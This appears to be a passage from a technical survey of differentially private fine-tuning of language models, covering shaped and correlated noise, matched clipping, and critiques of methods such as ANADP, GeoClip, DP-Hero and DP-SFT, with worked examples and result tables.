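The problem is now the same as for the ordinary Gaussian mechanism, with $m$ in place of $1/\sigma$. A standard privacy accountant therefore still works, with or without random batches, if the trainer sets its noise multiplier to $1/m$ for the largest $m$ that any record could cause.

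Under ordinary clipping, $v$ can be any vector of length up to $C$. The worst case is a gradient of length $C$ in the direction with the least noise, so the largest $m$ is $C$ divided by the smallest standard deviation.

### A two-parameter example

In a model with two parameters and $C = 1$, uniform noise with variances (1, 1) gives a worst-case $m$ of 1. Suppose some noise moves from the first parameter to the second, so that the inverse variances (one divided by each variance) are 1.75 and 0.25. Their average is still 1, but the standard deviations are now 0.76 and 2.

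| Change caused by a record | $m$ with uniform noise | $m$ with unequal noise |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1.32 |
| (0.71, 0.71) | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0.5 |

The worst-case sensitivity rises from 1 to about 1.32, which raises the epsilon of a single step from 4.4 to 6.1 at $\delta = 10^{-5}$. The squared sensitivities $m^2$ add up across steps, so for a record that is in every batch, 100 steps with the unequal noise leak as much as 175 steps with uniform noise. The guarantee is weaker even though the total noise variance more than doubles, from 2 to 4.57.

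Larger models allow a much bigger gap between the average and the worst case. With a million parameters, one parameter could account for almost the entire sum of the inverse variances, making the worst-case $m$ nearly 1,000 while the average inverse variance stayed at 1.

The trainer could restore the guarantee by multiplying all the noise by 1.32. The standard deviations would become 1 and 2.65, which is no better than uniform noise for the first parameter and much worse for the second. Under ordinary clipping, no other noise shape can improve on uniform noise either. To keep $m$ at or below 1 for every vector of length 1, the noise must have a standard deviation of at least 1 in every direction, and uniform noise meets that minimum exactly.

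In *Geometry of Sensitivity*, Xiao, Wan and Devadas (2023) proved a broader version of this result. Uniform noise has the smallest total variance among all Gaussian noise whenever the clipping rule treats every parameter alike, meaning that swapping two coordinates of an allowed gradient or flipping a sign always gives another allowed gradient. Unequal noise can therefore lower the total variance only if the clipping rule treats parameters differently. Capping the size of each coordinate as well as the gradient's length doesn't reduce the noise needed unless the cap shortens the longest allowed gradient.

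### Clipping to match the noise

The repair is to clip each gradient by its Mahalanobis length:

$$g \;\rightarrow\; \frac{g}{\max\left(1, \lVert\Sigma^{-1/2}g\rVert_2\right)}.$$

No record can then have an $m$ above 1. This is a form of the general method in *Some Constructions of Private, Efficient, and Optimal K-Norm and Elliptic Gaussian Noise* (2023). The method uses a linear transformation to fit all possible changes into a ball of radius 1, adds uniform noise, and reverses the transformation as post-processing.

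The three records from the first section show the effect. The noise is the same as in the two-parameter example.

| Record | Gradient | Ordinary clipping | Matched clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 4) | (0.6, 0.8) | (0.68, 0.90) |
| 2 | (0.3, −0.4) | (0.3, −0.4) | (0.3, −0.4) |
| 3 | (0, 2) | (0, 1) | (0, 2) |
| Sum | | (0.9, 1.4) | (0.98, 2.5) |
| Noise, standard deviation | | (1, 1) | (0.76, 2) |

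Both columns give the same privacy guarantee. Matched clipping raises the first parameter's signal-to-noise ratio from 0.9 to 1.29 and lowers the second's from 1.4 to 1.25.

The drawback of matched clipping is a tighter limit in the direction with less noise. Ordinary clipping would leave a gradient of (1, 0) unchanged, but matched clipping cuts it to (0.76, 0). The limit shrinks in proportion to the noise, so a single record at the limit is no easier to detect than before. Matched clipping helps when gradients are already small in the less noisy direction, because the tighter limit rarely affects them. If many records have large gradients there, it removes signal that averaging over more steps can't recover.

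Xiao and colleagues also worked out the best noise when different groups of directions have different clipping norms. If group $j$ has $r_j$ directions and clipping norm $c_j$, the variance in each of its directions should be proportional to $c_j/\sqrt{r_j}$. The total noise variance is then proportional to

$$\Big(\sum_j c_j\sqrt{r_j}\Big)^2.$$

For example, suppose a trainer clips the part of each gradient in 100 main directions to length 1, and the part in a million other directions to length 0.1. For a worst-case $m$ of 1, uniform noise would have a total variance of about 1,010,000. The best unequal noise has a total variance of 12,100, so the noise vector is about nine times shorter. But the noise in each main direction has 3.3 times the standard deviation it had before. Minimizing the total noise is a good strategy only if training can tolerate this increase. Noise does the most damage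 where the error curves most steeply, and those could be the main directions.

Replacing Gaussian noise with another kind offers little gain. In *General Gaussian Noise Mechanisms and Their Optimality for Unbiased Mean Estimation*, Nikolov and Tang (2023) studied private averages of records drawn from a known set. The best Gaussian noise has the shape of the smallest ellipsoid that encloses the set, where size is the sum of the squared axis lengths. For small epsilon, they proved that every private method whose answers are correct on average has nearly as much error as this noise, either on the given dataset or on a neighbouring one. The matrix mechanism is a special case in which the set is finite. How much a trainer can improve on uniform noise therefore depends on how much they can rule out about the gradients in advance.

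### Where the shape may come from

All of these proofs assume that the noise has the same shape whether or not a given record is in the data. A rule fixed before training, such as a set noise ratio between layers or a schedule that lowers the noise over time, satisfies this condition, and so does a shape measured on public text. If the public text poorly represents the private data, clipping removes more of the signal, but the guarantee still holds.

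The trainer can also use noisy gradients from earlier steps to set the shape of the noise. The attacker in the proof has already seen those gradients, and given what they contain, the next step's noise has the same shape for both datasets. *GeoClip* (Gilani, Tasnim and colleagues, 2025) relies on this post-processing argument when it estimates the shape of the gradients from past updates.

The trainer can't safely use the current step's gradients to set each parameter's noise level until it has added noise to them. Suppose it adds no noise to parameters where the current batch has no gradient. If Anna's record is the only one with a gradient in a particular parameter, a nonzero gradient there proves that she was in the batch, because without her it would be exactly zero.

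The leak can also come from small changes across many parameters. If a record changes the standard deviation of the noise by a fraction $h$ in each of $d$ parameters, this change alone adds about $dh^2$ to the average privacy loss. With a million parameters and a 1% change, that is about 100, compared with at most 0.5 for a step of uniform noise with $\sigma = 1$. A change of 0.01% would add only about 0.01, so noise that depends on private data isn't always disastrous. But a privacy proof has to show a limit on how much one record can change the noise, and clipping the gradients doesn't provide one. Such proofs exist for some private averages, but they require careful checks on the data beforehand.

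The trainer could instead use some of the privacy budget to learn the shape, but this takes many samples in high dimensions. According to *Dimension-free Private Mean Estimation for Anisotropic Distributions* (2024), learning the full covariance of Gaussian data privately takes at least on the order of $d^{3/2}$ samples if the estimate has to be good in every direction. Learning the average takes on the order of $d$ samples when the covariance is already known. With a million parameters, that is roughly a billion samples for the covariance and a million for the average. Learning only a few numbers, such as one per layer, would take far fewer samples than learning the full covariance.

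Statistics computed from the private corpus cause a different problem because one record can affect how training treats the others. Suppose a trainer counts the words in the private data and gives less weight to records that contain rare words. Removing Anna's record makes some words rarer, which changes the weight of every other record that uses them. If this changes the contributions of 1,000 records in a batch by 1% of $C$ each, the sum can change by up to $10C$, but the noise was chosen to hide a change of only $C$.

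Weights that depend only on a record's own text are safe, as long as they apply only to that record's contribution and never push it above $C$. For example, the trainer could halve the contribution of any record that contains a phone number. Removing Anna's record then removes at most $C/2$, and every other record keeps its weight. DP-SGD already does something similar when it shrinks each gradient by an amount that depends on that gradient alone. Rarity scores are also safe if they come from a public word list. But if the trainer also adjusted the batch's noise according to the texts in it, the size of the noise would again reveal something about who was in the batch.

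### ANADP

*Fine-Tuning Language Models with Differential Privacy through Adaptive Noise Allocation* (Li, Zmigrod and colleagues, 2024) proposed ANADP, which breaks these rules. ANADP adds less noise to important parameters, which it finds by scoring all parameters at each step as follows.

1. Multiply each parameter's value by its gradient in the current batch and drop the sign. The result estimates how much the model's error would change if that parameter were zero.
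2. Keep a running average of this estimate, and another of how far the estimate strays from its average. Multiply the two to get the parameter's importance. A parameter with a moderate but unstable effect can therefore still count as important.
3. Rescale the importance by subtracting the median and dividing by the distance between two quantiles. Call the result $x_i$ for parameter $i$, and call its average over all parameters $\mu$.
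4. Smooth the scores and shift them so that their average is 1. These operations simplify to $\bar I_i = 1 + (1-\alpha)(x_i - \mu)$, where $\alpha$ is a smoothing setting between 0 and 1.
5. Add noise with variance $\sigma_0^2/\bar I_i$ to parameter $i$, where $\sigma_0$ is the noise level that DP-SGD would use.

Li, Zmigrod and colleagues argue in a single sentence that the original DP-SGD privacy proof still applies, because the average score is 1 and the overall noise is therefore the same.

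Ramesh and colleagues identified two gaps in this argument. One is the problem in the two-parameter example, where the scores would be 1.75 and 0.25. ANADP fixes the average inverse variance and keeps ordinary clipping, so privacy depends on the parameter with the least noise. Fixing the average inverse variance also makes the total variance larger than DP-SGD's unless all the scores are equal. The formula can produce scores of zero or below, for which the variance has no meaning, so a working version needs strong smoothing or a minimum score.

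The other gap is that ANADP calculates its scores from the current batch's gradients before it adds noise to them. This makes the shape of the noise depend on the private data, so the standard accounting doesn't apply. Smoothing would reduce both problems, but the published argument doesn't bound the size of either.

Ramesh and colleagues treat the guarantee as unverified and know of no later proof that closes the gaps. Li, Zmigrod and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply or correction since the paper came out in November 2024.

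The reported gains are consistent but small. Li, Zmigrod and colleagues fine-tuned two sizes of RoBERTa, a model often used to classify text, on four tasks that included judging sentiment and spotting duplicate questions. They trained either all the parameters or a small added set, as in LoRA. Averaged over the tasks, ANADP was 0.7 to 1.1 percentage points more accurate than DP-SGD and recovered 17% to 31% of the accuracy that DP-SGD lost compared with ordinary training. ANADP increased training time by less than 5%.

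These comparisons match the stated epsilon, not the actual one, so they don't show that ANADP is more efficient. With ordinary clipping, any parameter that gets less noise than in DP-SGD also has a weaker guarantee. ANADP's accuracy gain may come partly or entirely from weaker privacy.

Li, Zmigrod and colleagues also used the Enron emails, a public collection of more than 500,000 messages, to test how easily an attacker could recover names and phone numbers. They used canary exposure for the phone numbers. Neither test found a significant difference between ANADP and DP-SGD. This suggests that ANADP doesn't leak badly in practice, at least under these attacks, but the privacy guarantee also has to cover a record whose gradient lies almost entirely in the parameters with the least noise.

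Ramesh and colleagues then repeated their FactScore test on GPT-J with ANADP. The table sets its scores beside the earlier ones.

| Articles and stated epsilon | DP-SGD | ANADP | Ordinary fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, epsilon 16 | 33.8 | 33.5 | 37.7 |
| AI, epsilon 8 | 31.6 | 32.0 | 37.7 |
| Science, epsilon 16 | 53.6 | 52.5 | 56.1 |
| Science, epsilon 8 | 53.5 | 53.6 | 56.1 |

The largest difference between the private methods is 1.1 points, in favour of DP-SGD, and the margins of error are about four points either way. ANADP reduced the number of false claims the model repeated from one article to the next. Its privacy guarantee is probably weaker than its stated epsilon implies, which should have given it an advantage in this test, but it showed no meaningful benefit.

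The location of the noise may be one reason. In the RoBERTa experiments, ANADP put more noise in the middle layers than in the first and last ones. Li, Zmigrod and colleagues see this as a strength, because earlier research had found that the middle layers store most factual knowledge, and extra noise there would hide sensitive facts. Ramesh and colleagues expect the same pattern to make the model less accurate. Both could be right, since the noise would obscure useful facts as well as private ones.

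A sound version of ANADP would calculate its scores from earlier noisy gradients and clip to match the noise. But the scores tend to be highest where gradients are large, so matched clipping would cut the signal most in the parameters that ANADP rates as most important. Xiao and colleagues' formula does the opposite and assigns more noise to the directions where a record can make a larger change. Any advantage would have to come from parameters that are very important to the model but in which each record's gradient is small.

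## Can noise follow the shape of the gradients?

Noise can follow the shape of the gradients without weakening the privacy guarantee if the trainer learns the shape from earlier noisy gradients and clips new gradients to match it. It is hard to learn the shape through the noise and to choose one that helps training. In the most careful test on a language model, shaped noise recovered about a third of the quality lost to noise when privacy was very weak, but only about 4% at an epsilon of 10.

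### GeoClip

GeoClip (Gilani et al., 2025) fits the noise to the way gradients vary from record to record. It extends AdaClip (Pichapati et al., 2019), which gives each parameter its own scale for clipping and noise. GeoClip also rotates the gradients, so it can exploit correlations between parameters.

1. Centre: subtract a running estimate $a$ of the average gradient from each record's gradient.
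2. Transform: multiply the result by a matrix $M$, which rotates it into directions that vary independently and rescales each one.
3. Clip the transformed gradient to length 1.
4. Average over the batch and add Gaussian noise that is equal in every transformed direction.
5. Map back: multiply by $M^{-1}$, add $a$ again, and update the model.
6. Use this noisy gradient to update $a$ and an estimate of the gradients' covariance, then calculate $M$ for the next step.

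Let $\lambda_i$ be the variance of the gradients along the $i$-th independent direction (an eigenvalue of the covariance matrix), let $\Lambda$ be the diagonal matrix of these variances, and let $U$ hold the directions. The trainer picks a limit $\gamma$ on the average squared length of a transformed gradient, which also means that clipping affects at most a fraction $\gamma$ of records. Gilani and colleagues proved that the transform with the least total noise under this limit is

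$$M = \sqrt{\frac{\gamma}{\sum_j \sqrt{\lambda_j}}}\;\Lambda^{-1/4}\,U^{\top}.$$

For a noise multiplier of 1, the total noise variance is then $(\sum_i \sqrt{\lambda_i})^2/\gamma$. Scaling every direction equally, as in DP-SGD, gives $d\sum_i\lambda_i/\gamma$ for $d$ directions.

Suppose there are 1,000 directions with variances $1, 1/4, 1/9$ and so on down to one in a million. With $\gamma = 1$, GeoClip's total is about 56 and the uniform total is about 1,644, so GeoClip's noise vector is 5.4 times shorter. The rotation also reduces the noise when parameters are correlated. If two parameters each have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.99, AdaClip gives them equal noise because their variances are equal, and its total is 4. GeoClip's total is 2.3, because the gradients barely vary in one of the two rotated directions.

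GeoClip puts more noise in directions where gradients vary more. In the 1,000-direction example, the noise variance is 7.5 in the first direction and 0.0075 in the last, compared with 1.6 in every direction under DP-SGD, which adds uniform noise. Only the first four directions get more noise than under DP-SGD. This is nearly the opposite of ANADP, which is designed to put less noise on the parameters that matter most. GeoClip's rule is the same as Xiao and colleagues' rule for directions with different clipping norms, except that it uses the typical size of the gradient in each direction instead of the clipping norm.

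### Less noise can do more harm

GeoClip's theory minimizes total noise because it uses a single upper limit on the curvature of the error. Real curvature differs by direction, and so does the harm from noise. For models trained to predict probabilities, such as language models, the curvature in each direction roughly equals the variance of the gradients in that direction once the predictions fit the data well.

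If the curvatures in the example equal the variances, the damage (the sum over directions of curvature times noise variance) is 2.7 for uniform noise and 9.0 for GeoClip. GeoClip does 3.3 times as much damage, even though its noise vector is 5.4 times shorter, because it concentrates the noise in the few directions where the error is most sensitive. Uniform noise is the best possible shape in this case.

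The result reverses if the optimizer divides each direction's step by the typical size of its gradients. Smaller steps in the steep directions cancel the extra curvature, so total noise is again the right measure and GeoClip regains its advantage of 56 to 1,644. Whether a noise shape helps therefore depends on the optimizer as well as the gradients.

### Learning the shape through the noise

GeoClip's covariance estimate includes the noise that GeoClip itself added. With batch size $B$ and $\gamma = 1$, the value that Gilani and colleagues used, the estimates $\hat\lambda_i$ settle where

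$$\hat\lambda_i = \lambda_i + \frac{\sigma^2}{B}\sqrt{\hat\lambda_i}\sum_j\sqrt{\hat\lambda_j}.$$

Suppose the gradients don't vary at all, so every true $\lambda_i$ is zero, and the estimate starts at the same small value in each of the $d$ directions. The noise multiplies this estimate by $d\sigma^2/B$. If $d\sigma^2$ exceeds the batch size $B$, the estimate grows, so the next step adds more noise and the estimate grows again.

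Gilani and colleagues cap the estimates, which stops the growth, but the noise becomes uniform again once every direction reaches the cap. LoRA at rank 8 has 16,000 trainable numbers for a single 1,000 by 1,000 matrix. With a noise multiplier of 1, GeoClip would need batches of more than 16,000 records to avoid this feedback. It would also have to store a covariance matrix with 256 million entries, or a trillion entries for a model with a million trainable parameters.

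The published tests were much smaller and covered synthetic, tabular and image data, but no language models. The table gives accuracy in percent at the strictest epsilon for each classification task. Median clipping keeps DP-SGD's uniform noise but sets the clipping norm to the median gradient length.

| Task | Trained parameters | Epsilon | GeoClip | AdaClip | Median clipping | DP-SGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
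| Breast cancer diagnosis | 62 | 0.67 | 87.9 | 84.9 | 81.4 | 77.3 |
| Malware detection | 484 | 0.26 | 90.8 | 88.4 | 77.8 | 88.0 |
| Clothing images, last layer only | 510 | 0.6 | 73.1 | 68.4 | 71.8 | 69.4 |

GeoClip did best in each comparison, but it's unclear how much shaping the noise contributed. On the clothing images, median clipping, which doesn't shape the noise, achieved about two thirds of GeoClip's gain over DP-SGD. The breast cancer and malware runs each lasted about 35 steps. At the suggested setting, each step replaces only 0.1% of the covariance estimate, so the starting guess of equal variance in every direction still had about 97% of the weight at the end. The gains on these two datasets probably came mostly from centring or from a better clipping scale.

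### Scaling before or after the noise

Most language models are trained with Adam, an optimizer that gives each parameter its own step size. Adam keeps a running average $\nu$ of each parameter's squared gradient and divides the parameter's step by $\sqrt{\nu}$, so parameters with small gradients still move. The simplest private version, called post-processing, feeds DP-SGD's noisy gradients to Adam. The noise adds about $(\sigma C/B)^2$ to every parameter's $\nu$. Where the gradients are smaller than the noise, $\nu$ comes mostly from the noise, so those parameters all get about the same step size and Adam loses much of its advantage over plain gradient descent.

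Ganesh, McMahan and Thakurta (2025), in *On Design Principles for Private Adaptive Optimizers*, compared three remedies. Bias correction subtracts the noise's expected contribution from $\nu$. Independent moment estimation spends part of the privacy budget on a separate noisy estimate of the squared gradients. The third remedy, scale-then-privatize, is a form of shaped noise:

1. Divide each record's gradient by $\sqrt{\nu}$ from the previous step, parameter by parameter.
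2. Clip the scaled gradient, average over the batch and add uniform noise.
3. Multiply by the same $\sqrt{\nu}$ to undo the scaling.
4. Use the result to update $\nu$ and take an ordinary Adam step.

The noise in each parameter is then proportional to the typical size of its gradient. Tian Li and colleagues had argued for this order in 2022 and 2023, because it avoids excess noise in parameters with small gradients.

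The other two remedies aim for the $\nu$ that Adam would have without noise, and Ganesh and colleagues argue that this is the wrong goal. Suppose a parameter's gradients are typically 0.01 and the noise has standard deviation 1. With an exact $\nu$, Adam divides by 0.01, so the update contains noise of size 100. Scale-then-privatize adds noise of size 0.01, which becomes 1 after the division.

They tested the methods on TinyBERT, a language model with about 4.4 million trainable parameters, which learned to fill in missing words in 1.7 million abstracts of research papers. Training took 2,000 steps with batches of 2,048. The table gives the average loss on unseen abstracts over 30 runs, where lower is better. The epsilons don't include the extra privacy from choosing batches at random, so the true ones could be smaller.

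| Method | Noise multiplier 0.134 (epsilon 149) | Noise multiplier 1 (epsilon 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Adam without privacy | 2.781 | 2.781 |
| Scale-then-privatize | 3.097 | 3.659 |
| Bias correction | 3.223 | 3.727 |
| Post-processing | 3.251 | 3.697 |
| DP-SGD without Adam | 3.373 | 3.726 |
| Independent moment estimation | 3.433 | 3.823 |

At the weaker privacy level, scale-then-privatize closed 33% of the quality gap between ordinary Adam and post-processing. At an epsilon of 10, it closed 4%. Results varied little between runs, so both gains are real, but the second is too small to matter much.

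The drop occurs because the noise becomes much longer than the gradient. In the low-noise runs, the averaged clipped gradient was about 27% of its maximum possible length, so the summed gradient was about $550\,C$ long. The noise was about $280\,C$ long at a multiplier of 0.134, but it is about $2{,}100\,C$ long at a multiplier of 1, nearly four times as long as a $550\,C$ gradient. Shaping moves noise from one parameter to another, but it can't recover a signal that much weaker than the noise.

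A better estimate of the shape wouldn't have changed this. Ganesh and colleagues ran scale-then-privatize with an exact $\nu$ calculated from noise-free gradients, which isn't private. The loss was 3.071 instead of 3.097 at the weaker privacy level, and the same at an epsilon of 10. The exact $\nu$ helped much more when they linked the noise across training steps, raising the share of lost quality that scale-then-privatize recovered at an epsilon of 10 from 10% to 27%.

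The experiments also give a reason not to extrapolate from small models. Independent moment estimation almost matched training without noise and clearly beat post-processing on a problem with a single parameter, but it was the worst method in the table on TinyBERT. With millions of parameters, most gradients are so small that subtracting the noise from $\nu$ leaves mostly error, and this bias correction made $\nu$ negative for 45% to 50% of the parameters in most steps. A negative average of squares is meaningless, and replacing it with a small positive number produces huge steps in parameters whose gradients are mostly noise.

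Scale-then-privatize makes the noise follow gradient size too closely by GeoClip's measure, total variance. Noise proportional to gradient size has the same total variance as uniform noise, while GeoClip's optimum makes the noise proportional to the square root of gradient size. Ganesh and colleagues didn't test this milder scaling. Full scaling still beat uniform noise when both used an exact $\nu$, so total variance can't fully explain the improvement. Clipping may explain some of it, because after scaling, a few parameters with large gradients no longer use up most of a record's allowed length.

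### Removing noise after adding it

Trainers can also use the gradients' shape after adding the noise. The gradient of one layer of a language model is a matrix, which can be written as a sum of patterns, each a row profile multiplied by a column profile. A pattern's strength is called its singular value. A few patterns usually make up most of the gradient (the matrix is close to low-rank), but uniform noise spreads evenly over all of them. A strong pattern can therefore stand out even when the noise has a much larger total norm than the gradient.

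Dadsetan and Rudzicz (2025), in *Sample-Efficient Differentially Private Fine-Tuning via Gradient Matrix Denoising*, used this to clean the gradients at no privacy cost, since it is post-processing. Random matrix theory gives a sharp threshold. For a layer with $m$ rows and $n$ columns and noise of standard deviation $s$ in each entry, a pattern is detectable only if its strength exceeds

$$s\,(mn)^{1/4}.$$

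The strongest pattern in pure noise has a strength of about $s(\sqrt m + \sqrt n)$, and adding a gradient pattern below the threshold doesn't raise the maximum strength above that level. The method compares the strongest pattern in each layer's noisy gradient with this limit. If that pattern is at least 2% above the limit, the method keeps only the patterns above the limit, shrinks each one by the amount derived from the theory, and rescales the result to the length of the noisy gradient. Otherwise it leaves the layer unchanged.

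In a 768 by 768 layer, the size used in RoBERTa-base, the threshold is about $28s$ and the noise matrix has a total length of $768s$, so a single pattern is detectable even if it is only 3.6% as long as the noise. At twice the threshold, the row profile recovered from the noisy matrix has a cosine similarity of about 0.87 with the true one.

Because of this threshold, the approach will miss patterns that only a few records share. Suppose the noise multiplier is 1 and each record's clipped gradient is spread evenly over 64 such layers, so that its length in each is $C/8$. Then about 220 records in the same batch must push a layer in exactly the same direction before the pattern becomes detectable, so a fact that appears in only three articles would not be detected.

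Dadsetan and Rudzicz fine-tuned two sizes of RoBERTa on four classification tasks at an epsilon of 6.7. The model predicts the sentiment of a film review (SST-2), whether a passage answers a question (QNLI), how two sentences are logically related (MNLI), or whether two questions mean the same thing (QQP). The reference column gives results from Yu and colleagues (2021), who trained privately for longer at the same epsilon.

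| Model and task | DP-SGD, 400 steps | With denoising, 400 steps | Longer private training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, SST-2 | 92.5 | 92.4 | 92.5 |
| Base, QNLI | 80.0 | 84.6 | 87.5 |
| Base, MNLI | 77.6 | 80.0 | 83.5 |
| Base, QQP | 81.9 | 83.1 | 85.7 |
| Large, SST-2 | 93.9 | 93.8 | 95.3 |
| Large, QNLI | 89.2 | 88.5 | 90.8 |
| Large, MNLI | 85.3 | 85.6 | 87.8 |
| Large, QQP | 84.1 | 84.7 | 87.4 |

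Denoising raised the average accuracy of the smaller model by 2.0 percentage points and left the larger model's unchanged. It sped up early training. On QNLI, for example, the smaller model reached 90% of the reference accuracy in 200 steps instead of 400. Denoising adds less than 1% to the training time. But the longer private runs were at least as accurate as the denoised ones on every task, so denoising saves computation but doesn't produce a better model for the same privacy.

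A later version of the paper, retitled *Re-examining low-rank adaptation for private LLM fine-tuning*, compared denoising with private LoRA on RoBERTa, Qwen and Llama models. LoRA fixes a low-rank form for the whole update in advance, while denoising is applied to find low-rank patterns in each noisy gradient. In the main comparison, the accuracy gain shrank between steps 200 and 400 in every case.

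The effect on the gradients fades in the same way. On SST-2, denoising raised the cosine similarity between the noisy and the clipped gradient by 0.094 in the first 50 steps but by only 0.007 in the last 50. On MNLI, the improvement was still 0.060 at the end. As training progresses, the shared patterns probably weaken and fall below the threshold.

Dadsetan and Rudzicz were puzzled that better-aligned gradients sometimes led to a less accurate model. A likely reason is that noise averages out over many steps, while a pattern that the denoiser removes at every step never gets learned. Removing weak patterns helps early on, when the model is still learning mostly from the strong ones, but limits its accuracy later.

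### Training in only a few directions

Dropping most directions before adding noise reduces the noise much more. In 2021, Yu, Zhang and colleagues proposed a cautious approach called gradient embedding perturbation. They used gradients from public data to find a small set of main directions, then split each private gradient into the part along those directions and the remainder. The remainder is usually short, so they could clip it tightly and add little noise to it. They kept it because discarding it would have biased every update.

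Methods that discard the remainder can't find directions outside the span of the ones they started with. GeoClip's low-rank variant for larger models tracks $k$ directions and deletes the rest of each gradient. As published, it starts with the first $k$ parameters, so every noisy gradient lies within those parameters. The updated directions do too, and the other parameters never change. The code presumably worked differently, since Gilani and colleagues report good results for this variant on models with up to 2,570 parameters. But the directions clearly have to come from somewhere other than the method's own noisy output.

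*Differentially Private Subspace Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes finding the directions with a short training run. Its method, DP-SFT, trains all the parameters for one pass over the data, saves the model at regular intervals, and finds the main directions in which the parameters moved. It then trains only in those directions, adding noise to 32 numbers (64 for MNLI) instead of RoBERTa-base's 125 million. At the same clipping norm and noise multiplier, this makes the noise vector roughly 2,000 times shorter. The table gives accuracy in percent, and IMDB is another set of film reviews.

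| Method, epsilon 4 where private | SST-2 | IMDB | QNLI | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 95.1 | 94.2 | 92.5 | 87.8 |
| DP-SFT, main result | 93.2 | 93.5 | 92.1 | 86.8 |
| DP-SFT, directions found privately | 78.9 | 86.0 | 65.7 | 35.8 |
| Private LoRA | 88.8 | 88.9 | 80.5 | 43.3 |
| DP-SGD on all parameters | 75.9 | 78.9 | 60.0 | 33.5 |

The main result appears to lose almost no accuracy to privacy, but its epsilon of 4 almost certainly doesn't cover the first stage. When Zheng and colleagues spent an epsilon of 3 on finding the directions and 1 on training, accuracy fell to the figures in the third row. On MNLI, which has three possible answers, that accuracy is barely better than guessing. The main result also hardly changes with the privacy budget, and SST-2 accuracy was 93.3% at an epsilon of 1. This suggests that the first stage ran without noise.

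A noise-free first stage would leak a lot about the private data, because the saved models trained on that data lie within the chosen directions. The second stage only has to find a few dozen coordinates to recover one of them. This also weakens another piece of evidence for the low-rank premise, that training in the chosen directions without noise came within 0.4 to 1.1 percentage points of ordinary fine-tuning. That result is expected if the directions include a good solution, so it doesn't show that gradients in general have only 32 useful directions.

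Zheng and colleagues also took the directions from a different dataset, which is legitimate if that dataset is public. Directions from IMDB gave 90.1% on SST-2, and directions from SST-2 gave 90.9% on IMDB. Both results are one to two points better than the paper's private LoRA baseline. But that baseline is weak. It used batches of 32, which makes the noise per example very large, and reached 43.3% on MNLI. Yu and colleagues had reached 83.5% on MNLI with the same model at an epsilon of 6.7, and 92.5% on SST-2, which is better than the result with transferred directions. The looser epsilon can't plausibly explain a 40-point difference, so most of DP-SFT's apparent gain on MNLI comes from the poorly tuned baseline.

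These language model tests all used classification tasks or average prediction loss, so they don't measure how well the models learned new facts, which is where private training reduces performance most. A method that keeps only the directions many records share would probably do worse on facts than on sentiment classification, because a rare fact contributes little to those directions.

### Shapes from public tasks, symmetries and earlier models

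Public data can supply a shape without any privacy loss, but it has to resemble the private data, and Ganesh and colleagues note that such data is rarely available in practice. A shape can also come from the structure of the network. LoRA multiplies two thin matrices together. At rank 8, if the trainer multiplies one of them by an invertible 8 by 8 matrix and the other by its inverse, the product doesn't change, and neither do the model's predictions on any text. No record's gradient has any component in the directions of such changes, so the trainer can leave those directions free of noise. But for a 1,000 by 1,000 weight matrix, they make up only 64 of the 16,000 directions, and removing their noise shortens the noise vector by 0.2%.

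By the same symmetry, making one thin matrix ten times larger and the other ten times smaller leaves the model unchanged, but noise added to the smaller matrix then changes the product ten times as much. Noise that is uniform over the parameters therefore does not affect the model uniformly. The trainer can choose the balance between the two matrices before training without weakening the privacy guarantee.

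Jacobian-guided noise is added to representations, the lists of numbers that a model computes from a text. It is designed for local differential privacy, where people add noise to their own data before sending it to anyone. If the recipient will use the representation in a known public classifier, the classifier's Jacobian (a matrix of how much each output responds to each input) shows which directions matter for the task. The sender can then put most of the noise in directions that have little effect on the classifier's outputs, but must also clip the representation to match. Local privacy needs much more noise than private training, because any two possible texts count as neighbours and there is no batch of other records to average over.

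The noise can also take its shape from the weights of the model being trained. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) proposed DP-Hero in *Revisiting Privacy-Utility Trade-off for DP Training with Pre-existing Knowledge*. It decomposes each layer's current weights into main directions and scales the next step's noise along them. Using the weights is safe because they are already differentially private. But DP-Hero clips gradients by their ordinary length, and its proof only matches the total noise variance to DP-SGD's, which isn't enough to guarantee privacy.

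For example, if a layer has two directions with eigenvalues 1 and 0.1, DP-Hero's formula gives them noise with standard deviations of 1.41 and 0.14 times the uniform level. A record whose gradient lies in the second direction is then about seven times easier to detect than under DP-SGD. The paper's text also recommends less noise in directions with high variance, but its formula adds more.

DP-Hero's tests covered only two datasets of small images, and its accuracy barely depended on the privacy budget, epsilon. On handwritten digits, its accuracy was about 98.1% both at an epsilon of 1 and with no privacy limit, while DP-SGD's fell from 97% at an epsilon of 8 to 95% at an epsilon of 2. DP-SFT's main results also barely changed with epsilon. Privacy requires more noise as epsilon shrinks, so accuracy that stays the same is a reason to check whether the stated guarantee covers the whole procedure.

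## Does linking the noise across training steps help?

Linking the noise across steps helps when the privacy budget is loose or the trainer can't choose batches at random. With random batches and a strict budget, most of the benefit disappears. In the main test on a language model, linking the noise raised classification accuracy by 8 to 12 percentage points, but the baseline was weak.

With correlated noise, each step's noise depends on the noise from earlier steps. Unlike the shaped noise of the previous section, correlated noise can have the same size in every parameter direction. In plain gradient descent, the final model depends only on the sum of the updates, so the trainer can add noise at one step and subtract part of it at the next.

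### A four-step example

Take a model with one parameter, a clipping norm of 1, a noise multiplier of 1 and four training steps. Each record joins only one step. Let $z_1, \dots, z_4$ be independent random draws. DP-SGD adds $z_t$ at step $t$. The correlated version adds $z_t - \tfrac12 z_{t-1}$, which cancels half of the previous draw. After four steps, the total noise is

$$\tfrac12 z_1 + \tfrac12 z_2 + \tfrac12 z_3 + z_4 \quad\text{instead of}\quad z_1 + z_2 + z_3 + z_4 .$$

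If the draws have variance 1, the totals have variances of 1.75 and 4.

But cancelling noise also gives an observer information about it, so the draws have to be larger. An observer can add half of the first noisy gradient to the second, half of that result to the third, and so on. Each result then contains only one independent draw, but a gradient from step 1 appears in all four results, multiplied by 1, ½, ¼ and ⅛. The square root of the sum of the squares of these factors is 1.15, so the draws need a standard deviation of 1.15 and a variance of 1.33. The table gives the variance of the noise in the running sum, with the same privacy guarantee in each row.

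| Noise | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Half cancelled | 1.33 | 1.66 | 1.99 | 2.32 |
| Fully cancelled | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

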